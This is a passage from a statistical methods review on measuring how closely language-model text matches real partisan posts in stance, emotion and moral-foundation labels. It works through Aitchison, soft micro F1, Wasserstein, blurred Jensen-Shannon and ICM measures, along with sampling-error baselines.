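Compositional data analysis is a branch of statistics for quantities that are parts of a whole, such as the minerals in a rock. John Aitchison, a Scottish statistician, developed much of it in the 1980s. His starting point was that such data carry information only in the ratios between the parts, so his distance compares ratios on a logarithmic scale:

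Aitchison distance = √(Σ (ln(*pᵢ* / *g*(*p*)) − ln(*qᵢ* / *g*(*q*)))²)

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the real and model values for label *i*, and *g* is the geometric mean of each list, the *K*th root of the product of its *K* values.

Ratios are attractive because they avoid the problem in the last example. Anger is twice as common as fear in both the real text and the over-optimistic model, whatever happens to optimism. A researcher comparing ratios would see that the balance of anger and fear is unchanged and that optimism is out of line with both. But ratios can't show whether optimism rose fivefold or the other two emotions each fell to a fifth. That depends on the total, which Aitchison distance ignores by design. The distance is the same for counts, prevalences and normalised shares, so model A still scores zero, while model B scores 0.65.

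Aitchison distance is also very sensitive to rare labels. Starting from the real prevalences, cutting anger from 0.60 to 0.30 gives a distance of 0.57. Cutting optimism from 0.10 to 0.01 gives 1.88, although it affects only nine posts in a hundred instead of thirty. If optimism never occurs, the distance is infinite unless the zero is replaced with a small value, and the result then depends on that value. Using 0.001 gives 3.76, and using 0.0001 gives 5.64. Classifiers are often least reliable on rare labels, so Aitchison distance is a poor default for emotions and moral foundations. It suits questions about the balance between a few common labels.

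### Keeping every post in the count

The simplest repair is to treat "no label" as one more label before normalising. If *nᵢ* posts carry label *i* and *n*₀ posts carry none, then

share of *i* = *nᵢ* / (*n*₀ + Σ *nⱼ*)

The 100 real posts now yield 120 assignments, of which 20 are "none" (a share of 0.17). For model A, 60 of 110 are "none" (0.55). Total variation from the real text becomes 0.38 for A and 0.08 for B, so A is no longer a perfect match. But the shares still mix two units, because a post with two emotions counts twice and a post with none counts once.

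Another option gives every post a total weight of one and splits it equally among the post's labels:

weight of *i* = (1/*N*) × Σ 1 / (number of labels on the post)

where the sum covers the posts that carry label *i*, and posts with no label go into a "none" category. A post that is angry and fearful adds half a post to each emotion. The real text comes to 0.50 for anger, 0.20 for fear, 0.10 for optimism and 0.20 for none. These sum to one without any further adjustment, so every distance for stance applies. Total variation is 0.40 for A and 0.10 for B, and it means that 40 or 10 posts' worth of weight in every hundred would have to move.

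Splitting assumes that more of one emotion in a post means less of another. It corresponds to what *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls label distribution learning, which predicts how much each label describes an item, whereas multi-label learning allows an item to belong to several classes. But a furious post that also mentions fear is usually no less furious. Suppose that every real post is only angry, while every post by a model is angry and half are also fearful. Splitting gives anger a weight of 1.00 in the real text and 0.75 in the model's, although anger is equally common in both.

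### Comparing one label at a time

Researchers can avoid forcing the labels into a single distribution by treating each one as a separate yes-or-no question. A post is either angry or not, so the prevalence of anger and its complement always sum to one. As Sebastiani pointed out, any measure for two classes therefore works for multi-label data. Moreo and colleagues calculate the two-outcome distance *d* for each of the *K* labels and take the average:

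average distance = (1/*K*) × Σ *d*((*pᵢ*, 1 − *pᵢ*), (*qᵢ*, 1 − *qᵢ*))

If *d* is total variation, each term is just |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|, and the result is the mean absolute difference that put B ahead of A. Other choices of *d* give the same order here:

| Two-outcome distance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, base 2 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Relative absolute error | 0.42 | 0.25 |

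Most of B's relative absolute error comes from doubling the rarest emotion. Moreo and colleagues used both absolute and relative error to test their methods of estimating prevalence, and reached the same conclusions with each.

A mean absolute difference is easy to explain. A value of 0.067 means that the share of posts expressing an emotion is off by 6.7 percentage points on average. Each label's difference is also calculated independently of the others. The over-optimistic model has a difference of zero for anger and fear and 0.40 for optimism, so its error is correctly attributed to optimism.

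As with absolute error for stance, though, the average depends on the number of labels. If the researchers had also looked for eight emotions that nobody expressed, the mean for model A would have been 0.045 instead of 0.167 for the same text. Reporting each label's difference beside the average removes most of the ambiguity.

He and colleagues (2023) made a cruder comparison of this kind. For each label, they took the probabilities for liberals and conservatives before normalisation and scored how accurately the model reproduced each side's tendencies. This checks whether the model's text shows the correct side as angrier, but it cannot replace a distance, because a model can rank the two sides correctly and still express far too little anger when writing as either.

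### Soft micro F1

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the length of the label list. They borrowed the idea from remote sensing, where a patch of a satellite image can be part land and part water. Ordinary F1 counts correct labels, and their version replaces that count with the overlap between two proportions, which is the smaller of the two. For prevalences it becomes

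soft micro F1 = 2 × Σ min(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*) / (Σ *pᵢ* + Σ *qᵢ*)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Model A gets 2 × 0.50 / 1.50, or 0.67, and model B gets 2 × 0.90 / 2.00, or 0.90. Adding eight emotions that nobody expresses changes neither score.

Subtracting the score from one turns it into a distance:

1 − soft micro F1 = Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*| / (Σ *pᵢ* + Σ *qᵢ*)

When both lists sum to one, this distance equals total variation. A study can therefore use the same formula to report total variation for stance and this distance for emotions. Ecologists have long used the formula, under the name Bray-Curtis dissimilarity, to compare species counts at two sites.

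Because the formula divides by the total number of labels, it penalises too little emotion more than too much. Model A has half as many labels as the real text and a distance of 0.33. A model with one and a half times as many (0.90, 0.45 and 0.15) has a distance of only 0.20, although its mean absolute difference is the same as A's. Common labels also dominate the result. Kurniawan and colleagues define a macro version that averages the scores of the individual labels, so that rare labels count equally. This lowers model B's score from 0.90 to 0.86, because B's worst error is on the rarest emotion.

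### Comparing whole label sets

None of the measures for separate labels can distinguish model C from real text. That requires treating each combination of labels as a class of its own, as in the table of 100 posts. "Anger and fear" then excludes "anger only", the shares sum to one, and the formulas for stance apply:

total variation over label sets = ½ × Σ |*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)|

where *P*(*S*) and *Q*(*S*) are the fractions of real and model posts whose complete set of labels is *S*. Here are all the measures for the same three models, each written so that zero is a perfect match:

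| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised shares, total variation | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Normalised shares, Aitchison distance | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| "No label" added, total variation | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Split weights, total variation | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 − soft micro F1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Label sets, total variation | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

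Every other row can be calculated from the distribution over label sets. For instance, adding up the shares of the sets that include anger gives the prevalence of anger, but the distribution over sets can't be recovered from the prevalences. The distance over label sets is never smaller than the largest difference in any single prevalence.

The obstacle is the number of possible label sets, which is 2,048 for eleven emotions. Real data are spread thinly even across the sets that occur. Moreo and colleagues describe one dataset with six emotion labels that contains only 27 of the 64 possible combinations, which is manageable. But in another, a collection of emails from the energy company Enron with 45 labels, about half of the emails have a unique combination. Two random samples of these emails would look far apart even though they came from the same source.

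Classifier errors also accumulate. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on each of eleven emotions, and its errors are independent, it labels all eleven correctly for only 57% of posts.

Researchers can reduce the number of label sets by merging rare ones into an "other" class or, as Moreo and colleagues did when estimating prevalence, by dividing the labels into small groups. Splitting 100 labels into 25 groups of four cuts the number of possible classes from 2¹⁰⁰ to 400, but any link between labels in different groups is lost. A simpler option is to compare the share of posts that carry each pair of labels. Eleven emotions make 55 pairs, and one pair is enough to distinguish model C's posts from real ones, since 20% of real posts have both anger and fear and none of C's do.

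### Stance and emotion together

The same approach can show whether a model attaches emotions to the right opinions. In this example, the target is a mask mandate, and each column describes 100 posts:

| | Real text | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the mandate, angry | 10 | 35 |
| Supports the mandate, not angry | 50 | 25 |
| Opposes the mandate, angry | 30 | 5 |
| Opposes the mandate, not angry | 10 | 35 |

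In both columns, 60 posts support the mandate, 40 oppose it and 40 are angry. Separate comparisons of stance and anger would each give a distance of zero, but total variation over the four rows is 0.50. Three quarters of the real opponents are angry, compared with one in eight of the model's, so the model's text has too little anger among opponents and too much among supporters.

A full joint distribution over three stances and eleven emotions would have 6,144 cells. A distribution over stance and one emotion has only six, because each stance can occur with or without the emotion. Researchers can calculate total variation over those six cells for each emotion and average the results. They can also report how common each emotion is among supporters and among opponents, which is easier to read and shows the direction of the error.

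### How the measures relate, and which one lawyers preferred

The best evidence on how these measures behave comes from the related task of predicting how a group of annotators will label a single text. Kurniawan and colleagues compared measures for this task across six datasets. For each text and label, they compared the proportion of annotators who chose the label with the proportion a model predicted.

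Kurniawan and colleagues first checked how the measures relate when the proportions sum to one. In 500 random simulations for each of several settings, one minus total variation, which they call soft accuracy, had a correlation between 0.92 and 0.98 with one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They also proved that soft accuracy never exceeds this Jensen-Shannon score if the divergence is in base 2. The difference can be large. When annotators split evenly between two labels and a model predicts 20% and 80%, soft accuracy is 0.70, but the Jensen-Shannon score is above 0.90, which they consider potentially misleading because it looks almost perfect.

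Multi-label data widen the gap. The researchers extended the Jensen-Shannon score by averaging over yes-or-no questions, as Moreo and colleagues do. They then tested RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text, after training it on each text's majority labels:

| Texts | Possible labels | Jensen-Shannon score | Soft micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments labelled for moral content | 8 | 0.743 | 0.591 |
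| Requests for legal help | 33 | 0.985 | 0.645 |

A request for legal help rarely involves more than a few of the 33 areas of law, so most of the 33 comparisons are between zero and almost zero. These comparisons probably account for much of the rise to 0.985. A study of eleven emotions or ten moral labels would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The legal texts also provided a test against human judgement. Practising lawyers in Australia read a request, then saw two sets of proportions for the areas of law involved, one from other lawyers and one from a model. Without knowing which was which, they said which was more accurate, and could choose both or neither. Kurniawan and colleagues correlated each measure with how often the lawyers chose the model's version, across about 25 combinations of language model and training method:

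| Measure | Correlation with lawyers' choices |
|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon score, averaged over labels | 0.692 |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.611 |
| Ordinary micro F1 | 0.442 |
| Ordinary macro F1 | 0.318 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.291 |
| Entropy correlation | −0.196 |

Entropy correlation measures whether a model is uncertain about the same texts as the annotators. Only the top two results were statistically significant. Kurniawan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their own soft measure agreed best with human preference, but the Jensen-Shannon score has the higher correlation, and with so few combinations the difference means little. The low result for soft macro F1 may be partly due to the study's design. The lawyers saw only areas of law with a proportion above 0.1, so they often could not see errors on rare labels, which the macro version emphasises.

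These figures come from the 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the journal version, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call soft micro F1 "one of the best metrics". In the preprint, they advised reporting both leading measures and emphasising soft micro F1 when readers need an interpretable number. This advice is reasonable whichever measure agrees better with lawyers.

### The multi-label Manhattan distance

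The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition used a per-label measure for one of its four datasets. Four annotators read 500 pairs of texts and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and they could choose more than one answer. Leonardelli and colleagues scored the teams' predictions by the multi-label average Manhattan distance:

distance for one text = (1/*K*) × Σ (|*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*| + |(1 − *pᵢ*) − (1 − *qᵢ*)|)

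They then averaged this over all the texts. The two terms in the brackets are always equal, so the result is twice the mean absolute difference, and its maximum is 2. The best team scored 0.233, so its predicted proportion of annotators was off by about 12 percentage points per label on average. A baseline that always predicted the most common answer pattern scored 0.595, or about 30 points.

The measure's formula reflects the individual labels but not their joint occurrence within a text, although Leonardelli and colleagues write that it reflects both. Suppose that one of two annotators chooses "follows" and "neither", and the other chooses "contradicts". If the first had instead chosen only "follows", and the second "neither" and "contradicts", each label would still have one vote out of two, so the distance between the two cases would be zero.

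### From single texts to whole collections

Kurniawan and colleagues compare a prediction with annotators' judgements of the same text, as does the competition. Real partisan posts and model posts are not paired in this way. To use the formulas on them, researchers treat each collection as one large item and replace the proportion of annotators who chose a label with the label's prevalence in the collection.

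This allows errors to cancel. If annotators find the first of two posts angry and the second calm, and a model predicts the reverse, the prediction is wrong about both posts. But each version has one angry post out of two, so the distance between them as collections is zero. Cancelling is right for comparing collections, where it doesn't matter which post is angry. However, it makes distances between collections smaller, so a competition score of 0.233 can't be used to judge whether 0.233 would be a good result for a model's posts about masks.

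Entropy correlation is calculated across many texts, so it has no equivalent for a single pair of collections. The competition's organisers could test whether one team beat another by comparing their scores text by text. They treated 0.233 and 0.308 as a tie on this test because the test set had only 50 pairs. Comparing two collections produces only one number, so researchers have to estimate its uncertainty by resampling the posts. The lawyers' preferences may not apply to collections either, because judging the labels on one legal problem is a different task from judging the mood of 2,000 posts.

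### When normalised shares are the right choice

Normalised shares measure the mix of labels, such as how much of the emotion conservatives express about masks is anger and how much is fear. Model A is a perfect match on that measure. Shares may well be the right choice for studying which moral arguments each side favours rather than how often it moralises.

Normalised shares can also help when the posts differ in length. In the earlier example, the prevalence of anger rose from 0.20 in one-sentence posts to 0.49 in three-sentence posts. If each sentence also has a 5% chance of expressing optimism, the prevalence of optimism rises from 0.05 to 0.14, and anger's normalised share falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. Matching the posts for length is better, but when that is impossible, normalising removes most of the distortion.

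Classifier errors are another reason to look at shares as well as prevalences. If a classifier finds 80% of every emotion in human text and only 60% of every emotion in model text, with no false positives, the measured prevalences are too low but the shares are still correct. Real classifiers miss some emotions more often than others, which distorts the shares too, so this isn't a reason to look at the shares alone.

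Anyone who reports normalised shares can restore the overall frequency of the labels by adding one number, the average number of labels per post:

prevalence of *i* = normalised share of *i* × average number of labels per post

In the example with three emotions, the average is 1.00 for real text and 0.50 for model A. A reader who has both the shares and these averages can see that A expresses emotions in the right proportions but half as often as real text does.

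## Distances that take account of order and similarity among labels

The distances covered so far, including total variation, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance, treat labels as unrelated. Suppose a model writes disgusted posts where real conservatives write angry ones. Total variation rises by as much as it would if the model had written joyful posts, though most readers would call disgust the smaller mistake.

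### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, adds this information as a table of costs. Picture each distribution as piles of earth, one pile per label. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the distance as the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves:

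Wasserstein distance = the smallest possible value of Σ *Tᵢⱼ* × *cᵢⱼ*

Here *cᵢⱼ* is the distance from label *i* to label *j*, and *Tᵢⱼ* is the amount moved from *i* to *j*. The amounts leaving each label must add up to its share in the real text, and the amounts arriving must add up to its share in the model's text. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that the result is total variation if the distance between any two different labels is 1.

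When the labels have an order and each step costs 1, a short formula replaces the search for the cheapest plan:

Wasserstein distance = Σ |*Fₚ*(*k*) − *F_q*(*k*)|

*F*(*k*) is the cumulative share, the total for label *k* and every label before it. The difference at each point is the amount that has to move across that point.

Here is a new stance example, with neutral in the middle:

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Total variation | Wasserstein |
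|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Model E | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model F | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first two cumulative shares are 0.6 and 0.9 for the real text, 0.5 and 0.9 for E, and 0.5 and 0.8 for F. In both models, the share of supporting posts is ten percentage points too low. E has ten points too many neutral posts instead, and F has ten points too many opposing posts, which are two steps away from support.

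Wasserstein distance can also reverse a Jensen-Shannon ranking. Of the two earlier models, D had the larger Jensen-Shannon distance because it had almost no neutral posts, but C has the larger Wasserstein distance (0.18 against 0.09) because nine percentage points of its posts shifted all the way from support to opposition.

With only two labels, probability can move only from one to the other, so weighting moves by how similar the labels are adds no information. Ruiz and colleagues call the Wasserstein and Manhattan distances exactly equivalent in this case, though by the usual definitions the Manhattan distance is twice as large. A comparison that treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question has only two labels at a time, so it can't take account of similarity between emotions.

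### Whether neutral lies in the middle

Model E's advantage over F depends on treating neutral as halfway between support and opposition. That is reasonable for a post that weighs both sides, but, as the first section noted, a neutral label often means only that a post gives no clue about its stance. For example, a post about the price of masks may be labelled neutral on a mask mandate even though it doesn't express a view halfway between support and opposition.

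Suppose the distance between support and opposition is still 2, and the distance from neutral to either side is *a*. If *a* were below 1, going through neutral would be shorter than going directly, so the sensible range is from 1 to 2. Model E's Wasserstein distance is then 0.1 × *a*, or 0.10 to 0.20, while F's stays at 0.20. The two models tie when *a* = 2, as they do under total variation. For three stances, what Wasserstein distance adds to total variation therefore depends entirely on *a*, and researchers can report the result for both *a* = 1 and *a* = 2.

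Leonardelli and colleagues made a similar distinction in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition. They used Wasserstein distance for two rating scales, one for sarcasm (1 to 6) and one for how closely two questions paraphrase each other (−5 to 5). They defined the distance between two ratings as the difference in their positions on the scale. They did not use Wasserstein distance for the multi-label dataset, whose labels were "contradiction", "neutral" and "entailment".

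The maximum distance depends on the length of the scale, so raw scores from different scales are hard to compare. The best score was 0.746 for sarcasm and 0.983 for paraphrases. Dividing these by the largest possible distances, 5 and 10, gives 0.15 and 0.10, so the paraphrase predictions are closer for their scale.

Researchers who compare models with survey respondents often choose the measure by the type of question. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered attributes such as gender, and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones such as age. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) makes the same division for opinions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an equally weighted average of the two distances, but an average hides cases like C and D, where the two distances disagree. *Emulate or Estimate?*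 (2026) reports total variation and Wasserstein distance separately, which is more informative.

### Costs from Plutchik's wheel

Emotions don't form a line, but the psychologist Robert Plutchik arranged eight basic ones in a circle, with similar emotions side by side. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) lists the opposite pairs as joy and sorrow, anger and fear, trust and disgust, and surprise and anticipation. He and colleagues placed the other three emotions on their list between neighbours, so love sits between joy and trust. The angle between two emotions can then serve as a cost:

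cost = angle between the emotions / 180°

| Move from anger to | Angle | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 45° | 0.25 |
| Optimism | 67.5° | 0.375 |
| Joy | 90° | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 90° | 0.50 |
| Fear | 180° | 1.00 |

These distances between labels fix the original problem, since anger is now half as far from disgust as from joy. But they create other problems. Anger is closer to optimism than to sadness, and it is as far as possible from fear, even though a post about a mask mandate may well express both fear and anger.

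According to the survey, critics have found no empirical support for the wheel's structure. Tweets about hurricanes offer mixed evidence. *Detecting Perceived Emotions in Hurricane Disasters* (2020) found that love appeared with optimism more often than with aggressiveness, as the wheel would predict. Yet disapproval and remorse both appeared with optimism, for example in a tweet that lamented the destruction and asked for donations.

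He and colleagues found that models express too little anger and too much optimism. A distance based on the emotion wheel makes this failure look small, because the wheel places anger close to optimism.

### Blurring both distributions

He and colleagues used the wheel without calculating a Wasserstein distance. They turned each pair of emotions into a proximity score, which is one minus the cost in the table above, and multiplied both distributions by the matrix of scores:

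blurred value of *i* = Σ (proximity of *i* and *j*) × (share of *j*)

They then took the Jensen-Shannon distance between the blurred distributions. Blurring moves some of each emotion's share to similar emotions, so a model that expresses disgust instead of anger gets partial credit.

The trouble is that blurring can make very different distributions identical. Take four emotions at right angles on the wheel. Joy and sadness have a proximity of 0 because they are opposites, as do anger and fear, and every other pair has a proximity of 0.5:

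| | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model text | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Real text, blurred | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model text, blurred | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two collections have no emotion in common, so total variation is at its maximum of 1. After blurring, it falls to zero and the alignment score is perfect. The same happens with the full matrix of eleven emotions, because any emotion's proximities to two opposites add up to one. Wasserstein distance based on angles around the emotion wheel avoids this problem. Every post must move 90°, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5, and it can be zero only if the original distributions are identical.

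If every column of the matrix has the same total, blurring cannot increase the distance. It then amounts to giving each post a random new label, with the same odds in both collections, which cannot make the collections easier to tell apart. In the small example, each column adds up to 2. In He and colleagues' published matrix, the totals range from 5.125 for disgust and sadness to 6 for love, which has more close neighbours on the list. After rescaling, a post expressing love therefore counts about 17% more than one expressing disgust. The guarantee doesn't cover this matrix, but the blurring is so strong that the distance should normally fall anyway.

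### Moral foundations have no agreed map

He and colleagues left the moral foundations unblurred because they knew of no structure like Plutchik's wheel for them. But moral foundations theory does predict two clusters. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity bind people into groups. Researchers could set a smaller distance between foundations in the same cluster than between foundations in different clusters.

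Studies of how language models represent these concepts give limited support for doing so. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared the directions that correspond to six foundations (the usual five and liberty) inside open models. The predicted groups did not appear, and the most consistent pairing was care with purity, which belong to different predicted groups. But the test was weak, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so its *p*-value could not fall below 0.10.

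*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and concluded that they distinguish the moral foundations much as people do. It also found that post-training rearranges some of the relationships among the foundations, so distances between foundations taken from one model may not suit another. Using a model's distances would also be somewhat circular, since the aim is to measure how far models are from people.

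With ten labels, the virtue and vice pairs offer a simpler structure. The distance between two labels could be 0.5 if they belong to different foundations, plus another 0.5 if one is a virtue and the other a vice. Harm would then be 0.5 from both care and cheating, and 1 from fairness. It would be a mistake to set the distance within a pair close to zero, because a model that praises caring where real partisans denounce harm has changed the tone of the debate, even though the foundation is the same.

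Researchers can also learn the distances between labels from data. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (Frogner, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) did this for photo tags by representing each word as a list of numbers and measuring the distances between the lists. The method suits tags such as "river" and "lake". It is riskier for emotions and morals, because words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, and opposites such as "care" and "harm" often appear in similar contexts. How often annotators confuse two labels is probably a better guide. If readers regularly disagree over whether a post expresses loyalty or authority, those two labels should be close together. Without such evidence, the safest choice for moral foundations is to make all labels equally distant from one another, which gives total variation again.

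### When the totals differ

Ordinary Wasserstein distance requires two distributions with the same total, so the normalisation problem arises again for emotions and moral foundations. In the previous section's example, model A expressed each emotion half as often as real people did. Its rates summed to 0.50 and theirs to 1.00, so no transport plan can match one set to the other.

Frogner and colleagues relaxed the requirement. Their version lets a plan leave some probability unmatched and adds a penalty for it. Without a smoothing term that speeds up the calculation, and with one penalty weight γ for both sides, they minimise

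Σ *Tᵢⱼ* × *cᵢⱼ* + γ × (mismatch with the real prevalences) + γ × (mismatch with the model's prevalences)

Each mismatch is a form of KL divergence that also works for lists with different totals. For model A nothing needs to move, and the result is 0.086 × γ. Model B had ten points too little anger and ten too much optimism. Moving them at the wheel's cost of 0.375 comes to 0.0375, which is the most that B can score:

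| Penalty weight γ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.86 | below 0.0375 |

Model A is no longer a perfect match, which is an improvement on normalising. But γ sets how heavily expressing too little emotion counts relative to expressing the wrong one, and it has no natural value. Frogner and colleagues developed the measure for training classifiers. In a test with 1,000 photo tags, adding a Wasserstein term to the standard training objective gave predictions closer in meaning to the real tags. This shows that such a term can help a classifier learn, but it doesn't show which γ suits a comparison of two collections of posts.

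Another solution avoids γ by moving whole posts between classes. Each combination of emotions is a class, and the distance between two classes is the number of labels that change. Turning "anger and fear" into "anger" counts as 1, and turning "anger" into "optimism" counts as 2. The overall distance is then 0.50 for model A, 0.20 for model B, and 0.40 for the earlier model C, which matched every prevalence but never combined anger with fear. A distance of 0.50 means that matching the two collections takes 50 label changes per 100 posts. This measure includes posts without emotions, and it gives small mismatches less weight relative to large ones than total variation over label sets does.

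### A measure for labels arranged in a tree

Some labels form a hierarchy. The EXIST competitions ask teams to decide whether a post is sexist and, if so, to choose one or more of five categories, such as objectification. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, argue that mistaking a sexist post for a harmless one is worse than confusing two kinds of sexism, and that F1 treats these errors alike. Their measure builds on information content (IC), which is higher for rarer labels:

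ICM = 2 × IC(prediction) + 2 × IC(truth) − 3 × IC(both combined)

Suppose we apply this to moral content. Half of all texts are moral and half are not, so either label carries 1 bit. One text in eight expresses care and one in eight expresses fairness, so each of those carries 3 bits. For a text about care:

- Predicting care scores 6 + 6 − 9 = 3, the best possible.
- Predicting fairness scores 6 + 6 − 15 = −3. The combined labels carry 5 bits instead of 6, because "moral" is common to both and counts only once.
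- Predicting "not moral" scores 2 + 6 − 12 = −4.

ICM-Soft, the version for annotators who disagree, replaces each label with the proportion of annotators who chose it. These proportions can add up to more than one, so they need no normalisation. But the raw scores are hard to interpret. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, came first in categorising sexist memes with a score of −2.89, which is 0.35 on the normalised scale, where 0 is no better than an empty answer and 1 is perfect.

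ICM-Soft compares a prediction with annotators' judgements of the same text, and uses a label's variation across many texts to estimate how informative the label is. It therefore can't directly compare two unpaired collections. The label hierarchy can still supply the distances between labels that Wasserstein distance needs. For instance, two negative emotions could be 0.5 apart, and a negative and a positive emotion could be 1 apart.

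### Testing how much the costs matter

The choice of costs can decide which model looks better. Suppose that the real shares are 0.6 for anger, 0.3 for fear and 0.1 for optimism. One model is too optimistic (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4), and another is too fearful (0.3, 0.6 and 0.1):

| Measure | Too optimistic | Too fearful |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (equal costs) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein, wheel costs | 0.11 | 0.30 |
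| Wasserstein, positive and negative groups | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance after blurring, base 2 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The optimistic model is much closer to the real text than the fearful one with wheel costs, but twice as far away with costs based on positive and negative groups. Blurring with the eleven-emotion matrix also reverses the Jensen-Shannon order of the two models. It raises the optimistic model's alignment score (one minus the distance) from 0.67 to 0.91 although the model's text is unchanged, so blurred and unblurred scores are not comparable.

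A quick calculation can show whether such a reversal is possible. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives two limits:

smallest cost × total variation ≤ Wasserstein distance ≤ largest cost × total variation

If the ground distances between different labels all lie between 0.5 and 1, a model with a total variation of 0.10 has a Wasserstein distance between 0.05 and 0.10, and a model with a total variation of 0.25 has one between 0.125 and 0.25. The first model is therefore closer to the real discourse, whatever the exact ground distances. For all eleven emotions on the wheel, the ground distances start at 0.125, so one model's total variation would have to be more than eight times the other's to guarantee which model is closer.

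When the limits overlap, researchers can recalculate the distance with several plausible sets of costs. They can also raise every cost to a power between 0 and 1, as Frogner and colleagues did in an experiment with handwritten digits. A power of 0 makes all the costs equal, and a power of 1 leaves them unchanged. With a power of 0.5, the optimistic model's distance under wheel costs rises from 0.11 to 0.18, while the fearful model's stays at 0.30.

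It is best to fix the costs before looking at the results and to publish the full table. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* warns that the choice of distance can be arbitrary unless researchers say which properties they need, and a table of costs leaves even more room for choice. If different plausible costs give opposite rankings, the ranking depends on whether replacing anger with optimism is judged worse than replacing it with fear, and readers will learn more from the shares of the three emotions than from any of the distances.

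## Sampling error and baselines: deciding whether a distance is large

Suppose a model's posts about mask mandates have a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.12 from real conservatives' posts. Part of that distance comes from chance, because researchers compare samples rather than everything that conservatives or the model might write. Judging whether the rest is large requires a baseline, such as the distance between liberals' and conservatives' posts, which could be more or less than 0.12.

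### Why samples from the same source differ

Two random samples of conservative posts from the same source rarely contain exactly the same share of angry posts. A distance ignores the direction of each difference, so these chance differences don't cancel out when averaged, and the average distance between such samples is above zero.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, show that sampling error raises the average distance even when the groups really differ. They studied speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016 and measured how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. There were 508,352 different phrases, so one party used many of them more than the other purely by chance. The uncorrected measure made the parties' language appear to have been much further apart in the past than it is now.

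When the researchers assigned parties to speakers at random, the measure still showed a large difference that rose and fell over time much as the original did. The apparent trend came mostly from changes in the amount of recorded speech. After correction, the parties' language differed little until the early 1990s and then diverged sharply.

### The expected distance when each text has one label

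For single-label data, the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence has a simple approximation. Let *pᵢ* be the true share of label *i* in the source, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* its shares in two random samples of *n* and *m* texts. When the samples are similar,

Jensen-Shannon divergence ≈ ⅛ × Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *pᵢ*

The average squared difference between two independent sample shares is

*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

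Dividing by *pᵢ* leaves (1 − *pᵢ*), and adding this up over *K* labels gives *K* − 1. So

expected divergence ≈ (*K* − 1)/8 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

in natural logarithms. The square root gives the typical distance:

| Texts in each sample | 3 labels (stance) | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

With base-2 logarithms, these distances are 20% larger. Total variation has a similar noise floor for stance. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on both sides, total variation averages about 0.07 with 100 texts per side and 0.02 with 1,000.

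Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derived the formula for use in monitoring credit-risk models, and found that KL divergence is four times as large under the same conditions. The formula also follows from *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026). For samples of equal size, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mutual information between a text's label and its source. When label and source are unrelated, that paper's formula for the average mutual information in a sample gives (*K* − 1)/(4*n*).

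Karasan and Hekimoğlu probably described the set-up of their simulation incorrectly. They report an average divergence of 0.0023 for ten categories and two samples of 500 observations each, but their formula gives 0.0045. The lower figure would be right for two samples of 1,000, or for one sample of 500 compared with a fixed distribution.

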